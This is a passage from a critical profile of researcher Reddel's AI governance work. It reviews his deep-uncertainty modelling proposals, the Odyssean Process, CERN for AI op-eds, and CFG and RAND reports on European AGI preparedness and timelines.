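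Reddel still disliked combining different things into a single measure. When a reader suggested "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, as a measure of success, he replied that it lumps a lot together and that he would rather optimise several independent measures at once. Elsewhere he called the widely used figure of 10% for existential risk from AI this century "implausible", but did not make clear whether he found it too high, too low or too precise.

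Using separate measures has a drawback, because the search returns more policies with each added objective. The post lists 16 possible measures, many of them overlapping. He doesn't suggest using them all in one model, but even a few could be too many. The search in his thesis that returned tens of thousands of policies had only five objectives.

Checking the model would be harder still. A climate modeller can compare results with physics and past temperatures, but there is no historical record of AGI. Reddel suggested in the earlier debate that planners should take seriously anything a well-validated model can produce. Validation is the main obstacle for AI, and without it, tens of thousands of runs may mostly reflect the modeller's own assumptions.

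Reddel called his AI examples very rough and preliminary. When a reader asked to see the method in practice, he replied that nobody had yet used DMDU for AI governance. He said he was in the early stages of defining measures, and hoped that some organisation would get funding to build the models. He doesn't seem to have published such a model himself since.

The academic paper *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* also describes AI governance as deeply uncertain, and gives more specific reasons than Reddel does, such as the feedback loops that arise when developers train AI on synthetic data. It recommends early intervention that can scale up, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger regulation in time. A government could adopt all of these without building a simulation, so the recommendations support Reddel's premise more than his proposed method.

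### The Odyssean Process

Reddel hoped that the Odyssean Institute, where he was Deep Uncertainty Lead, might take on such work if it found funding. In the same 2023 reply, he wrote that he was part of the institute, so he seems to have stayed involved after starting his job in Brussels.

The institute's method, the Odyssean Process, has three parts. Experts first scan the horizon for risks and uncertainties. Modellers use DMDU to look for policies that hold up across many futures and serve several goals. A citizens' assembly of perhaps 100 people then discusses the findings, and its members' values feed back into the modelling. *Exploring novel approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk through policy*, a funding pitch from the Odyssean Institute, adds that the team wants to map how risks are connected and find the points where intervention would have the most effect.

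Reddel's title suggests that he was responsible for the modelling, but it's unclear how much of the overall design was his. The clearest sign of his influence is that the Odyssean Institute cited his first forum post when defending its approach to modelling.

When the institute announced the Process on the forum, one reader who had skimmed the white paper still couldn't tell what the Process was. The reader asked for a concrete problem it could solve, such as choosing the colours of a new metro line. The institute explained how the steps would apply to a metro line, but said that the Process was meant for much harder problems. It preferred not to choose a specific use because it wanted the method to work across many fields. It did give examples of the separate parts in use, such as DMDU in Dutch flood planning and deliberation in Irish citizens' assemblies. These examples are reasonable evidence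 for the parts, but they don't show whether the parts work better together.

Another reader worried that ordinary citizens couldn't check sophisticated modelling, so whoever controlled the model could quietly control the assembly. The institute replied that citizens would deliberate by themselves before hearing from the experts, and would make the final decision. It would also teach them about the limits of the models. These measures protect citizens' values from the experts' influence better than they protect citizens from a faulty model. Having several expert teams present competing models, as the reader suggested, would guard better against faulty models.

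A third reader asked how much the Process would improve decisions, which parts could be skipped if time were short, and whether anyone had tested it on past decisions. The institute answered that nobody had yet combined all three parts. As for the shortage of time, it argued that governments should do this work before a crisis so that they can act quickly when one comes.

The first full attempt is about AI. The Odyssean Institute began with expert foresight exercises in February 2026 and planned to finish with a National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom in November. When it announced the assembly, it was still recruiting fellows to help with causal loop modelling, which maps how risks feed into one another. Such a map is useful groundwork but doesn't by itself test policies against thousands of futures, so the part of the Process closest to Reddel's expertise may be the least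 developed. The institute's update on the first run doesn't mention him.

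## The AI policy work he led and co-wrote

At the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Reddel's programme produced reports, op-eds and submissions to the European Commission. These relied more on published research and expert judgement than on the simulation models he had recommended in 2023. He co-wrote nearly everything that carries his name. The programme began with one very large proposal, for a publicly backed European AI laboratory, and later argued more broadly that Europe should prepare for AGI without knowing when it will come.

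### A "CERN for AI"

Reddel's own views are clearest in two op-eds he wrote with his colleague Bálint Pataki soon after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024. Both call for an AI institute modelled on CERN, the European nuclear research centre. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, they wanted the institute to compete with the leading private companies by 2026 and estimated that it would need some 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips on at most five campuses. The second op-ed, the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, first appeared in The Parliament Magazine. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research budget.

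Reddel and Pataki argue that top AI chips cost too much for any single European company or country, and that existing models are too unreliable for sensitive uses such as running critical infrastructure. A jointly funded institute could afford the chips and work on trustworthiness, which they think private companies neglect. It would keep its most sensitive research under tight security and run a more open tier with industry.

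These aims are in tension. Reddel and Pataki expect the institute to avoid the "dangerous competitive dynamics" of the leading companies because it would serve society instead of shareholders. But they also propose a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models, and a deadline of about two years. Both would put the institute under some of the pressures it was meant to escape. They also write that nobody has yet built a provably lawful, ethical and robust model, so it isn't obvious that a lack of chips is the obstacle.

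*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a longer plan for the institute's research arm. Reddel was also an author, listed last of five, and Juijn was the corresponding author.

In 2024, Reddel and Pataki warned that this might be the EU's last chance to catch up. By December 2025, the geopolitics report he co-wrote listed as an open question whether Europe needs to build frontier models at all. That report had eleven authors, so the shift may reflect a compromise more than a change in his own views.

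### When AGI might arrive

RAND published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which Reddel co-wrote, on 16 December 2025. It reviews about 300 English-language sources and contains no new forecast or model.

Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches humans at economically useful cognitive work. This is the third of their four milestones. AI would first match humans at AI research, then at science more broadly, then at cognitive work in general, and finally at all work, including physical work. They think progress could follow that order because AI research offers plentiful data and clear measures of success. OpenAI's definition arguably includes most physical labour, so people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

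The first evidence for their dates comes from other people's forecasts. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave "high-level machine intelligence" about a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by late 2024 it had moved to 2031. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI is much less uniform:

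| Type of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit mathematical models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Individual and group judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% |

These numbers are hard to combine because Metaculus's definition includes robotics, while Epoch AI's review concerns "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Negele and colleagues find the judgement-based row broadly consistent with a separate review of expert forecasts, but both reviews draw on Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

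The second kind of evidence is about what goes into AI. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result roughly every eight months. Together they give yearly growth in "effective compute" of about

$$5 \times 2^{12/8} \approx 14$$

which Negele and colleagues round to 15. They then look for anything that would stop this growth. Developers have used most of the high-quality text on the internet, but models can now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Electricity is tighter. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's entire generating capacity. The authors expect some slowdown but no hard stop before 2030.

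This check can find a shortage of chips, data or power, but it can't show that more of them will produce AGI. The International AI Safety Report, which the authors cite as a serious counterargument, suggests that AGI may require several paradigm shifts. In reply, they claim only that arrival between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, is plausible enough to plan for, not that AGI is likely by any date. That claim is defensible but nearly impossible to prove wrong, since it has no probability and no firm lower limit.

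### The forecast a year later

The forecast's trend in how long a task AI can complete has become outdated faster than the rest of it. Negele and colleagues used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which showed that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. On that trend, models would complete month-long tasks by 2031, which might be enough to automate much of AI research.

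METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The older trend, starting from about one hour in March 2025, would have given roughly seven hours by then. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to ignore. If the faster pace continued from 27 hours, models would reach a working month of about 167 hours in the autumn of 2027. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so the results are most relevant to the first rung of the ladder and less relevant to work that depends on unwritten knowledge.

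Two founders of Google DeepMind now expect AGI before the window opens. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

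Negele and colleagues had already warned that company leaders have incentives to be optimistic, although these leaders also see upcoming models before anyone else. The review Negele and colleagues rely on suggests that such forecasts may be several years too early, but probably not decades. Adding several years to Hassabis's estimate gives a date in the early 2030s, still within the report's range. So the late-2026 evidence doesn't overturn that range, but it makes the early end and the words "or even earlier" matter much more than 2040.

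### What Europe stands to lose

The geopolitical argument is that if AI can do nearly all the work people do, and more cheaply, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Countries with AGI could grow their economies faster than their rivals and decide who gets access to the technology. They might also gain a military lead through faster weapons research and large autonomous forces. Rivals who fear this could race to build AGI, cut corners on safety, or sabotage each other's projects.

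Economists disagree about the first step. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only 1.1–1.6% to GDP over ten years, while others predict growth of well over 10% a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, which organisations will adopt slowly. Negele and colleagues accept that neither explosive growth nor a military upheaval is inevitable, and note that weapons that immediately transform warfare have been rare. They argue that Europe should still take the risk seriously before the dispute is settled.

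They judge readiness by whether governments understand frontier AI, whether Europe has the resources and leverage to influence it, and whether its plans are coherent. To assess governments' understanding, they compare the EU AI Office's starting budget of €46 million with about €113 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, although the EU office covers far more people and has legal enforcement powers. Germany has no equivalent institute. They consider this one of the easier gaps to close, since the experts exist and governments mainly need to hire them.

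The figures on resources look worse, but some are weaker than they appear:

| Measure | Europe's position | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 6–12 months behind US and Chinese leaders | Based on Mistral, the main European developer |
| AI computing capacity | About 5% of the world total, against 75% in the US | The data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers |
| AI start-up funding | About 6% of the world total | First half of 2024 |
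| Industrial electricity | 158% dearer than in the US | 2023 prices |
| Firms using AI | 13.5% in the EU, against about 8% in one US survey | The surveys use different methods |

The 5% figure needs the most care. Negele and colleagues warn in a footnote to the full report that the data may misrepresent the overall picture, but they give the figure without that warning in the executive summary.

Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Using this leverage would be risky because ASML depends on American technology, Europe depends on the United States for defence and cloud services, and China could retaliate. Access to the EU's market also gives Europe leverage, but less if companies find it easier to withhold features from Europe than to follow its rules.

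On planning, the paper finds the EU's programmes ambitious but scattered and too small. The InvestAI programme promised €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money. Five planned "gigafactories" would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. This supports the claim that Europe couldn't soon match the leading American companies. The paper mostly leaves for later the question of whether Europe needs to match them.

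### A report to prepare for AGI

Negele and colleagues' main recommendation is that the President of the European Commission order an AGI Preparedness Report. A politically prominent and technically credible figure would lead a small expert team, finish within about six months, and present the results to the European Council, where national leaders meet. The team would ask how Europe can benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, how its institutions and societies can cope with rapid change, and how it can support international stability.

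Negele and colleagues take Draghi's report as their model and credit its effect to a clear mandate, an authoritative leader with 11 expert staff, and specific proposals with named owners and timelines. They would go further by recruiting people from frontier AI companies and paying them several times normal EU salaries if necessary.

The obvious objection is that Europe would respond to an urgent problem by commissioning another document. A year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, by one count. The authors raise this objection themselves and reply that mistakes would be expensive, that AGI affects nearly every area of policy, and that technical details could change the right response. For example, hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if AI development took a different direction.

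That is a good reason to think before spending, but it doesn't explain why governments would act on the new report when they have acted on so little of Draghi's. The paper argues that Draghi's report still changed the terms of debate and made inaction harder to defend. That is rather slow success for a problem that may leave only a few years to act. Some of the measures the paper discusses, such as hiring technical staff for the AI Office, don't need to wait.

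They also argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays useful if progress is slow, while preparing for slow progress leaves Europe exposed if it is fast. This resembles the reasoning about regret in Reddel's forum posts. Their argument holds for expertise and emergency planning, but much less for the data centres that they say could be wasted.

### Twenty options for five futures

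*AI Preparedness*, the next major report from the Centre for Future Generations' AI work, addresses that problem more directly. It takes its longlist partly from the geopolitics report. Reddel is connected to *AI Preparedness* through the programme he directed.

The report looks for policies that would help in five futures. In "Plateau", progress slows and open models spread. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete over AI. In "Diplomacy", an accident or a credible threat pushes governments to cooperate. In "Takeoff", AI systems fully automate their own development.

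Evaluators began with more than 40 measures. They rated each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, said how confident they were in it, and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario.

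Like decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), this approach looks for robust policies by testing them against several futures. Experts judge the options against five futures written in advance, whereas the simulation method Reddel described in 2023 generates thousands. The experts can therefore easily miss a combination that nobody wrote down. Because they also vote, an option's place on the list depends partly on how much they liked it.

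AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure is one of the six most urgent options. CFG reasons that automated attacks happen too fast for people to handle by hand. The option is a convincing candidate for a robust policy because attackers can use AI in any of the five futures, including the one where progress slows and open models are easy to misuse.

The case for a high-security sovereign data centre is less clear-cut. The argument is that it takes years to build, so Europe has to start before it knows whether it will need one. Building it early is like buying insurance, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the price. The data centre would matter a great deal in an arms race, when foreign providers might cut off access, and probably less if AI progress plateaued and good models were widely available.

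The option at the top of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) list, a unified EU capital market, would make it easier for European AI companies to raise money. CFG rates it very urgent, but also low in political tractability and high in difficulty. Yet CFG warns governments against picking only the options they like, arguing that the measures work as a system and that doing only some of them "doesn't deliver partial results". If so, scoring the options one at a time was the wrong test, because the plan is only as robust as its least likely part, which may well be the capital market.

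The laboratory from the 2024 op-eds is on the list too, now as a long-term project that depends on other measures.

### Research and trustworthy AI

The Commission already had a plan, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), to support the use of AI in research and research on AI itself. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also proposed that RAISE become the research arm of a CERN for AI. The submission cites four reports Reddel co-wrote, so it draws heavily on his work whether or not he drafted it.

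CFG wanted RAISE to have two parts. A central hub would bring researchers and computing power together to work on trustworthy general-purpose models. Outside the hub, programme directors would fund teams across Europe for limited periods, as the American research agency ARPA does. RAISE would be legally independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries, and could start on rented computers before the gigafactories were ready.

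The two-part design is a sensible response to how widely Europe's researchers are spread. The submission is less careful in contrasting the roughly 2% of research spending that AI companies devote to safety with 50–90% in "other industries". That range might fit a few safety-critical sectors, but it can't describe industry in general.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* builds on the same CERN for AI reports, two of which Reddel co-wrote. It recommends investing in AI-driven cybersecurity, independent testing of AI models, and governance mechanisms built into AI chips. Its best argument is that developers mostly evaluate their own models, and outside testers who depend on voluntary access have a reason to be lenient. Clear legal requirements would reduce that conflict of interest.

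The chip mechanisms could let countries check whether a rival is keeping to an AI agreement, somewhat as nuclear inspectors do. CFG admits that the technology is unproven and that users might get around it. It nevertheless estimates a market of €13–75 billion by 2034, assuming that the mechanisms capture 1–6% of projected chip sales. The estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption and on governments requiring the mechanisms.

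### The scenario *Europe 2031*

Europe 2031 has seven authors, including Juijn and Michiel Bakker, who had both worked with Reddel on the geopolitics report. Reddel did not co-write the scenario, but it covers many of the same concerns in fictional form.

The story opens in Washington in March 2031, where six people are deciding Europe's future while Caroline Dubois, a French policy worker, waits down the corridor. It then goes back to January 2025, when Dubois works at the European Commission. Her friend Christian Vogt, who runs an AI company in San Francisco, keeps telling her how fast AI is moving. Her colleagues take a cheap Chinese model as proof that Europe can catch up without huge data centres, and later take a disappointing OpenAI release as proof that AI has stalled. A Franco-German plan for a well-funded research organisation misses its deadline because funders want to see results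 first, which it can't produce without funding.

The scenario uses these scenes to show how reasonable doubts about AI hype can add up to inaction, which is hard to convey in a table of computing shares. But it follows a single path and mixes real events with invented ones, so its ending can seem more certain than the evidence allows. It is better read as an illustration of how Europe could fail than as further evidence that it will. *AI Preparedness* considers five possible futures without settling on one, to avoid suggesting such certainty.

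### Signs of influence on EU policy

When it announced the move to Arq, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) claimed that its research had been "cited in official EU strategies". It did not name the strategies or the cited reports, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The claim also covers all of CFG's research, so any cited work might not have involved Reddel.

The CERN for AI campaign is the work most likely to have influenced EU policy. The EU later created RAISE, which Negele and colleagues describe as inspired by the CERN for AI model. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed a European AI research council modelled on CERN in July 2024, before either op-ed appeared. Reddel and Pataki were pushing for a larger version of that idea, and they acknowledged that others had made similar proposals.

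CFG makes a similar suggestion about money in *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, writing that the InvestAI programme followed calls for action from CFG "and other organizations". The timing is consistent with CFG's influence, but equally consistent with the influence of anyone else who had asked for more investment. Better evidence would be a Commission document that adopts something specific to CFG's design, such as the two-part structure for RAISE, and credits CFG.
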